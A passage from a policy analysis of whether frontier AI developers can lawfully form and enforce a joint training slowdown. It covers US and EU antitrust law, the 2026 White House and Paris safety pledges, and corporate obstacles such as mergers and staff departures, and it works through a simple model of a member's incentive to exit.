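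The other big labs endorsed the idea within hours, but endorsements are not binding. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced that it wanted to slow down. Its conduct was mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September the company launched products designed to make AI more independent, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

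### Why states may limit output and companies may not

Oil-exporting countries can agree to pump less as a matter of foreign policy, but oil company managers who made the same agreement could go to prison. An American trade union sued the members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, over their oil prices in 1978. The courts dismissed the case, and an appeals court held in 1981 that American judges should not rule on the oil policy of sovereign states. The United States and China could therefore agree by treaty to limit AI training, and developers that obeyed the resulting national laws would not be conspiring with each other.

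#### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few types as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

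The rule of reason might not help the developers much either. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would make engineering work dangerous. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and no industry may defend itself by trying to prove otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not the developers' customers.

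The developers could also draw on a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. The Court judged limits on televised games by the rule of reason, even though they restricted output, because teams in a league must agree on some things to have a product at all. It still struck the limits down. To use this reasoning, developers would have to argue that nobody can offer safe frontier AI without a common limit, and the incentives in the race give that argument some support.

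Few company lawyers would want to test that argument. A successful plaintiff gets three times its loss, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. If 20 million subscribers each overpaid by $5 a month for a year, their loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion, and any one developer might have to pay it all. The attorneys general of the 50 states can also sue, so a promise of leniency from the federal government would not be enough.

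#### European law

Article 101 of the TFEU forbids companies to make agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint slowdown almost exactly. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the Commission does not have to prove that it did harm. But unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 always lets companies defend their agreement by showing that it meets four conditions. No court has applied these conditions to AI training, so the right-hand column is a judgement about how the argument would go.

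| Condition | A joint limit on training |
|---|---|
| It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress | Arguable, since models would be safer but arrive later |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Likely, since a disaster would harm users too |
| The restriction is indispensable | Plausible, if no developer can afford to slow down alone |
| Competition survives in a substantial part of the market | Doubtful, if every leading developer takes part |

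European precedents include rulings both for and against agreements between competitors to limit what they make or develop. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that Irish beef processors had set out to restrict competition when they agreed to cut their industry's capacity by a quarter, although a government task force had recommended the cut. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But in 1999 the Commission allowed manufacturers of washing machines to stop making their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit.

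A training limit would resemble the washing machine agreement in its aim but the beef agreement in its form. EU law therefore seems more open than American law to a safety defence, but developers could not be sure in advance that the defence would succeed. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

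#### How the design of a pause changes the risk

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme under American law.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Hold on the developers |
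|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure only |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium, because one firm's failure still stops another's work | The contract with the auditor |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | High, with a danger of per se illegality | Promises to each other |
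| A statute orders developers to stop at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | The law |

The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement existed.

An unlawful agreement would also fail to bind its members. Article 101 makes it void, and American courts will not normally force a company to carry out an illegal restraint of trade. A developer could sign, leave without the required notice and demand its deposit back, and the other members probably could not enforce the agreement in court. A developers' body created by private contract therefore needs protection from antitrust law before it can have enforceable exit terms.

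### The search for an exemption

By June 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead writes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work. AI companies then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

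Some senators were willing to help. They tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September. Four days later came news of the first legal attack, in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the business formerly known as xAI.)

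The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, and several chief executives praising the same essay is not in itself an agreement. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers paid more or got less, which will be difficult if no developer delayed a model. But even a weak lawsuit can force companies to hand over internal messages, and that prospect will probably make their lawyers more cautious about joint talks.

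The Trump administration refused to support the exemption. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

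No exemption appears to have become law by early December. In mid-November, lawyers were still debating whether a joint slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection, the question that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors. The developers' legal position was therefore much the same as in June, except that they had since been sued.

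### Existing law, a supervised exemption or a cartel

One group of lawyers thinks the companies do not need an exemption for most of what they want. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). American law does offer some:

- Competitors may jointly lobby a government to impose a slowdown on all of them, since antitrust law does not forbid petitioning.
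- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits.
- A registered research venture gets the rule of reason and ordinary instead of triple damages.
- Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

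These routes would probably cover shared tests, incident warnings and research on safeguards, but they fit a training limit badly. A research venture exists to do research together, and a training limit would prevent some of it. It's also doubtful that a law for supplying the country's defence needs would cover an agreement to make less of a product.

Felstead does not want a general exemption either, since the AI industry is already concentrated. He favours a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that keep it from covering up ordinary collusion. An act of Congress ordering developers to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. An intermediate approach has worked in finance. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers could not be sued for fixing their commissions through the New York Stock Exchange,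 because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's supervision. Hassabis's proposed standards body could get similar protection for a slowdown if Congress gave a federal agency the power to approve or reject the slowdown.

Opponents see the request as an attempt to form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and suggest ways to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. An example shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Suppose two developers each earn 100 a year and spend 60 of it on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that spending and their customers have no alternative, each developer's profit rises from 40 to 70. Customers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. The agreement is profitable whether or not AI is dangerous, so a developer's willingness to sign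 is not evidence that it is concerned about safety.

Ferguson's objection is weaker, because regulation takes years to pass and a company could honestly want an exemption in the meantime. His suspicion would be justified if the companies wanted the exemption but resisted the regulation. Congress could test this by making the exemption temporary and requiring that an outside body set the limit, that a government official attend the meetings, and that the companies not discuss prices, customers or release dates. A cartel would gain much less from an exemption on those terms.

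### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies met President Trump and signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed too. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

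1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

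The companies transferred no powers. They will meet regularly to update standards and best practices, but no common body can decide that a company's controls are too weak. The external auditor is also a weaker check than Amodei's embedded evaluators, because the reported text does not guarantee it the access an employee has. The text includes no limit on training and no mention of a slower pace.

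Companies have little need for partial membership, since each designs its own controls and decides how strict they are. The reported text has no terms for leaving, so a company that changed its mind could stop participating and lose, at most, some reputation. Duball notes that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself doubted that outsiders could get into such complex models.

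Basu reports that Amodei called the pact only a start, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as largely settled. Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to Duball. The pact's text leaves open whether the controls should one day become law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute by Londono (2026), welcomes the pact as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary.

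The pact shows what competitors can safely sign under current law, because a developer's promise to audit itself restricts nobody's output. Regular meetings between rivals carry more risk, and an antitrust plaintiff could cite Huang's remark to reporters that developers are "moving together as one" as evidence of coordination.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies together signed a second agreement, hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists fewer governments and adds the Japanese company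 Sakana AI. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks.

The French presidency published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Governments and developers will share information about serious incidents. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will put in place ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use".

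That last duty goes further than the EU's AI Act, which largely leaves out what happens before a model goes on sale. But the duty only requires a developer to have a switch. Nobody else can order the developer to use it, and there is no agreed level of risk at which the developer must do so.

The Paris Call has no enforcer of its own. Developers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the strength of the duty depends on the country. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the most important authority is the American government, which did not sign and prefers to let developers police themselves. Signatories will only explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and the group is right about enforcement.

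The declaration has no formal opt-outs, but its wording allows informal ones. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore sign the declaration and decide case by case whether the duty applies. It sets no notice period or other condition for leaving.

| | Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
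|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Six companies and the US president | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Main duties | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Common testing, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports |
| Enforcer | None | None of its own; national authorities |
| Limit on training | None | None |
| Terms for leaving | None reported | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both. Meta and Google accepted the American pledge but not the Paris Call, and of the two only Google accepted the EU's code. On 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed another list of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Developers can in effect choose which duties to accept, which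 would not work for a training limit.

A developers' body could copy Amodei's embedded evaluators and the shutdown duty from Paris, and give an independent authority the power to trigger the shutdown. The United States and the EU would each have to order the training limit by law or clearly authorise it before any developer signed. An American exemption alone would leave the developers exposed to Article 101 as long as they sold their models in Europe.

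## Where companies differ from states as members

Even if governments made a common training limit lawful, the EU's mechanisms might not hold companies to it. Unlike a state, a company can be sold to a competitor, go bankrupt and disappear, or lose its best staff to a new firm. These differences make companies harder to bind than states, although they are easier to bind in one respect, because ordinary courts can seize their money.

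### A home state can override a company's promises

A developer's own commitments count for little once its home state intervenes, as the US government showed in June 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the order stated it did not authorise any compulsory licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid any foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

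The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and said rival models could already find the same software flaws. Agencies in the same department had approved Fable days before its launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

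The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the order (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of being offered it. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

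The EU's principle of primacy would not work in a developers' body, because it depends on national courts putting the common rules ahead of national law. If a government ordered a developer to act against its promise to the body, a court in the developer's home state would enforce the order, and contract law would normally excuse the breach.

The orders of 2026 kept models off the market, but a government could also push a developer to go faster. Earlier that year the US defence department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive that label. On 5 June the US government directed its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. It could put similar pressure on a developer that kept to an international training limit.

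Yet a home state that supports the limit is a far better enforcer than any the EU has. Hungary has ignored the Court of Justice's asylum judgment for years, while Anthropic received a government order it thought wrong and obeyed it the same evening. The founders therefore need the home states' signatures as well as the companies'. Each state should promise never to order a developer to exceed the limit, and to tell the other members at once if it breaks that promise. The state has to give this notice because a government can forbid a company to disclose a national security order.

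### Companies merge, move and fail

In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). xAI's parent had billions of dollars in debt and much less revenue than SpaceX, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) treats the sale as a rescue.

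States also merge, though rarely, and the EU can cope because its law applies to its members' territory. When East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990, European Community law applied there from the first day, with some temporary exceptions. Companies have no territory, so their duties cannot be attached to it. If xAI had joined a developers' body in 2025, its contract would probably have survived its sale to SpaceX, but SpaceX would not have been a party to that contract and could have trained a larger model in another subsidiary.

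Other deals would cut the link completely. A buyer that takes only a developer's chips and model weights normally does not take on the seller's promises. An American bankruptcy court can let a failing company drop a contract, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that it may never collect. A developer can also train its models elsewhere. Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026) reports that Musk wants to use the merger to build data centres in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps legal control of it, so these data centres would still have a home state, but inspectors could hardly visit them.

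The body should design the duties it imposes so that they still apply after a sale. Whoever holds a model's weights should take over the duties to test and protect the model. A change of ownership should take effect only once the buyer has accepted the training limit for its whole corporate group. The limit should apply to large clusters of chips, whoever owns them and wherever they are.

Chips are the most promising of these. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number and records each transfer, with random audits. Governments would let a company assemble a large cluster only if it accepted oversight, and countries without certified regulation could not import the chips. Belfield argues that controlling chips is easier than controlling nuclear materials, because many steps in making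 AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Withholding chips would work much like the EU's withholding of money from Hungary and Poland, but would put more pressure on a developer, which cannot easily get advanced chips elsewhere. However, the developer could still use the chips it already has, unless they need a renewable licence to run. The approach also depends on Belfield's assumption that computing power will go on driving progress. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large clusters less important.

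### Staff can leave and start a rival

A group of OpenAI employees, including vice president of research Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. By June 2026 investors valued it at more than $900 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). OpenAI's former chief scientist and former chief technology officer have since founded their own companies.

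The nearest equivalent in the EU would be a region that broke away from a member state. The European Commission holds that such a region would be outside the EU and have to apply for membership. That is a deterrent for Catalonia, which would lose its place in the single market. But the founders of a new AI company could benefit from being outside a developers' body, since the training limit would not apply to them.

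A developer can do little to hold its staff to the limit after they resign. California, where most American frontier developers are based, voids almost all contracts that forbid an employee to join or start a competitor. Trade secret law bars former employees from taking code or model weights but lets them use their general skills. It would also be unwise to stop researchers from leaving, because resigning lets them protest against a reckless employer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

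Home states would therefore have to apply the limit by law to anyone who trains above a certain scale, including companies that did not exist when the body began. Under the EU's accession procedure, a newcomer has no duties until it has applied and every member has agreed, which would leave the most dangerous newcomers unbound. The body would get some warning of a new rival, because frontier training is expensive and the rival has to buy or rent its chips from somebody. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars, which would confine them to perhaps five to ten companies. But the warning may be short. xAI released its first chatbot about eight months after its founding in 2023.

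A member's whole research team can also leave together, which is close to the member leaving the body without notice. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its three founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection still existed, but its frontier research had moved. The British competition authority decided that it could review the hiring as a merger, then cleared the deal. A developers' body could similarly treat an employer that takes over most of a member's research team as that member's successor.

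### Companies can switch legal routes

In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, found a way to bypass the international regulator of the seabed beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining there on behalf of its members, which include 172 states and the EU. A company needs a contract with the ISA and a state to sponsor it. The Metals Company's subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, signed a 15-year exploration contract with the ISA in 2011.

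Exploration has not led to mining because the ISA, which began writing the rules for commercial mining in 2014, has still not finished them. The United States has never joined the convention and issues its own permits under a 1980 law. In April 2025, a week after President Trump ordered officials to speed up those permits, another subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied for one covering 25,160 square kilometres of the Pacific. In the announcement, which appears in Ocean Mining Intel's *TMC USA Submits Application for Commercial Recovery of Deep-Sea Minerals*, the chief executive, Gerard Barron, blamed "continuous delay at the international level".

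When the company announced its plan that March, the ISA's Secretary-General warned that unilateral mining would violate international law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In July 2025 the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company was still keeping to its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries responded by suing the ISA before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but ordered the ISA to give the companies a fair hearing, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

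Two days later the ISA's Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract by five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026), after finding that the subsidiary met all the criteria for renewal. The company keeps its exclusive rights under the international system while seeking permission outside that system to mine many of the same areas. Greenpeace called the extension a dangerous precedent. But cancelling the contract would have removed one of the few ways the ISA can influence the company, and expulsion is a poor sanction for a developer for the same reason.

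The American route is not certain to succeed. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued in September over the US government's handling of the exploration application, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

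Article 50 is designed for a member that announces its wish to escape the rules, and the notice period starts from that announcement. The Metals Company did not have to leave, so it never gave notice. Its position resembles what Weiler called selective exit, in which a member stays but ignores unwelcome duties. National courts stopped states from doing this inside the EU, but courts in member states cannot stop a company from turning to the courts and agencies of a country that never joined.

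A developers' body could close the gap with a rule that a member counts as having given notice of withdrawal if it applies to an outside government for permission to exceed the limit. The rule would have to cover parent and sister companies, because The Metals Company used one subsidiary for its international contract and another for its American application. In March 2026 the ISA's members were still arguing about what liability its mining rules should place on parent companies, and a developers' body should settle that question before it admits any members.

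Barron's complaint also has some merit. The chair of the ISA's own technical commission reported in July that many contractors had slowed their exploration and blamed the missing rules. When a body takes more than a decade to decide what its members may do, they have a good argument for going elsewhere.

### Investors in place of citizens

A government that consents to a treaty answers to voters and usually needs its parliament's approval. The EU builds on this accountability by counting each state's population in its majority votes. A company consents through directors elected by its shareholders. Most people who would suffer in an AI disaster are neither shareholders nor customers, so a unanimous vote of developers would be little evidence of whether the public accepts the risk.

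Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. But under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong.

Investors can also reward a departure immediately. The Metals Company's share price jumped on news of a date for the American decision, before anybody knew what the decision would be. British voters had to wait years to see what leaving the EU would cost them, but a developer's shareholders could sell at a profit on the day it gave notice, whatever happened afterwards. The two leading start-ups are preparing to list their shares, which will make their managers more sensitive to how investors react.

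Developers also own parts of each other. No EU country holds shares in another, so each vote in the Council is at least formally separate. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Google has a stake in Anthropic, and Amazon, which trains its own models, has invested $13 billion in it. According to The Irish Times, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the US government about the capabilities of frontier models shortly before the June order.

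The rule requiring four votes out of five is meant to stop any single member from blocking a training limit. Cross-holdings could defeat it, because a developer with enough influence over another member could block a limit alone. The body should therefore count members with substantial cross-holdings as one vote when they vote together against a limit. The public should also have a voice, so parliaments in the home states should approve the founding treaty, and people with no stake in the industry should hold seats on the board, as they do at FINRA.

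### Courts can make a company pay

Money is usually easier to collect from a company than from a state. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos. More than ten years later, the owners were still looking for Russian assets that courts would let them seize. The EU could collect Hungary's fine only because it owed Hungary money. A company usually has bank accounts, buildings and customers in countries whose courts enforce contracts. The New York Convention of 1958 also requires courts in more than 170 countries to recognise foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions.

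#### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh shows what this can achieve. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Within weeks, global fashion brands signed the Accord with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The brands promised to require repairs at their suppliers' factories and to make sure the factories could afford them. Inspectors checked the buildings, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promise.

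The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016. The brands disputed whether the cases could go ahead, and in September 2017 the tribunal ruled that they could, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). Both brands then settled before the hearing, 17 and 15 months after the unions had filed. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret and never decided whether they had broken the agreement.

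One of the brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. When the unions filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from completing about half of its repairs to more than 90%, but many others were still near half.

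The wider results are good. By 30 June 2026 inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories the programme now covers and had confirmed that 81% were corrected, according to the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) of the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020. The agreement, now called the International Accord, has also grown. According to the Accord, the brands and unions renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more, and 300 brands from 26 countries have signed.

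Arbitration probably deserves only part of the credit. Walmart and Gap refused to sign in 2013, partly because they feared lawsuits, and joined other North American companies in a separate programme that unions could not enforce. In 2018 that programme reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both programmes cut off factories that refused to cooperate, and factory owners' fear of losing Western brands' orders may have done more to get repairs made than the brands' fear of arbitration. The refusal also shows that strict enforcement can keep large companies out. IndustriALL acknowledges that some brands left the union-backed programme, that its renewals were precarious and that factory owners' lawsuits threatened its ability to work in Bangladesh.

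#### Adapting it to training limits

The Accord's most useful feature is that it let unions bring cases. Brands might have tolerated each other's failures, but the unions represented people who could die in a fire. Developers have more reason than clothing brands to report a rival that cheats, because they lose customers if it gets ahead. They might still keep quiet if they were all cheating a little. A developers' body should therefore let groups other than the developers bring cases too, such as a government's AI safety institute or an organisation of the developers' employees.

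This strengthens the EU device of direct effect and avoids the delay of the EU's two-stage infringement procedure. But 15 months is too long for a dispute over a training run. Commercial arbitration can move faster under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, which allow an emergency arbitrator to issue a temporary order within 15 days.

An order to stop training would be more effective than damages, which cannot take away a company's lead. Courts can punish a company that disobeys such an order, though a determined company can still delay complying. In 2021 an American judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other payment methods. In 2025, after nearly four years of litigation, she found Apple in contempt for evading the order.

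It would be hard to calculate the damages owed to each member for a rival's illegal training run. The members could fix a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that is unreasonably large compared with the likely loss, and English courts apply a similar rule. A deposit required by statute would therefore be safer than one that rests only on a contract.

### An exit calculation

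The differences can be put together in a simple test of whether a developer would stay. It uses five quantities:

- *R* is the number of months that rivals need, after a member gives notice, before they can match its training.
- *N* is the notice period in months, during which the leaver still obeys the limit.
- *G* is what each month of head start is worth to the leaver.
- *B* is the bond it forfeits, meaning the deposit it paid on joining.
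- *A* is the value of the access it loses, such as approval to sell its models in the members' markets.

The leaver's head start is *R* − *N* months, or zero if the notice period is at least as long as the response. A member stays if

*G* × max(0, *R* − *N*) < *B* + *A*.

The numbers below are invented, and money is in billions of dollars. In the starting case, rivals need 10 months to catch up and the notice period is 4 months, the length Finke proposed for states, so a company that leaves gets a 6-month head start. Each month of head start is worth 3, for a total of 18. The company loses a bond of 5 and access worth 10, for a total of 15, so it leaves. Each later row changes only the values listed in it.

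| Change from the starting numbers | Gain from leaving | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 15 | Leaves |
| Notice rises from 4 to 6 months | 12 | 15 | Stays |
| Rivals respond in 8 months, not 10 | 12 | 15 | Stays |
| A month's head start is worth 2, not 3 | 12 | 15 | Stays |
| Bond rises from 5 to 10 | 18 | 20 | Stays |
| Access is worth 15, not 10 | 18 | 20 | Stays |
| Governments let the leaver keep selling, so access lost is 0 | 18 | 5 | Leaves |
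| A month's head start is worth 10, not 3 | 60 | 15 | Leaves |
| The same, with 9 months' notice | 10 | 15 | Stays |

In this example, a small change to any one term is enough to keep the member from leaving, but some terms are more dependable than others. The threat of losing access can disappear if a government wants the leaver's models for itself, or if the leaver finds another legal route to its customers. The value of a month's head start could rise steeply if AI begins to automate AI research, as the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories expect. If each month were worth 10, with 4 months' notice and access worth 10, it would take a bond of 50 to keep the member, and few developers could put up that much cash.

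Rearranging the formula shows that the notice period must be longer than *R* − (*B* + *A*)/*G*. That is 5 months with the starting numbers and 8.5 months if a month of head start is worth 10. As *G* grows further, it approaches *R*, the whole time that rivals need to respond. Once notice is as long as the response, the head start is zero and its value no longer matters. The notice period therefore deserves more of the founders' attention than the bond. Anything that helps the remaining members respond faster, such as a reserve of chips, lets them demand less notice.

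#### Preparation before the notice

The formula assumes that the race starts when the leaver gives notice, but a developer that plans to leave would do better to start in secret. If it has already hidden *P* months of forbidden training by then, its head start becomes *P* plus max(0, *R* − *N*). If the notice period is 10 months, as long as the response, a developer with 6 hidden months still gains 18 and loses 15, so it leaves, and a longer notice period would not change that.

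Only inspection can address hidden training. With 10 months' notice, the member stays if *G* × *P* is less than *B* + *A*, so on the starting numbers inspectors would have to find hidden training within 5 months. If a month's head start is worth 10, they would have a month and a half. Annual inspections would be too infrequent in both cases, which is a strong argument for evaluators who work inside the company all year.

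Some preparation for leaving is legal, as it was for the United States before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A developer could build data centres, hire researchers and collect training data without breaking any limit. Inspectors could report these preparations, but the body could not forbid them without running the company.

The model omits other things that could tip the result either way:

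- A leaver shares the danger of a race. If its managers take that danger seriously, a head start is worth less to them than its commercial value.
- Other members may follow the leaver out and shorten its lead, which makes leaving less attractive but does more damage to the limit.
- A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose. The bond deters it only if the body already holds the money, and lost access deters it only if it expects to survive.
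- The gain may not rise evenly. A lead of two months might be worth almost nothing and a lead of six months might decide the market.

The calculation shows which facts the founders need to find out before they choose a notice period. It doesn't give the length of that period, because nobody has measured *G* or *R* for real developers.

### Which EU devices work for companies

A device marked "transfers" would work for companies in almost the same form. One marked "fails" needs a replacement.

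| EU device | Result | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Conferral | Transfers | Companies and home states can both hand over a defined power and keep the rest |
| Subsidiarity | Transfers | It keeps pricing and product choice with the developers |
| Direct effect | Transfers, and is stronger | Rivals and outside parties can sue a company that has assets to seize |
| Primacy | Fails | A company must obey its home state, so the state has to accept the limit too |
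| Majority voting weighted by population | Needs change | Equal votes, with linked companies counted together when they oppose a limit |
| Filling gaps by unanimity | Fails | One developer could protect a loophole; updates should pass unless a majority objects |
| Opt-outs | Needs change | Safe for sharing test data, never for the training limit |
| Enhanced cooperation | Needs change | A small group can share tests, but a limit must wait for the largest developers |
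| Fines and withheld money | Transfers, and is stronger | A deposit paid in advance, court orders and control over chips |
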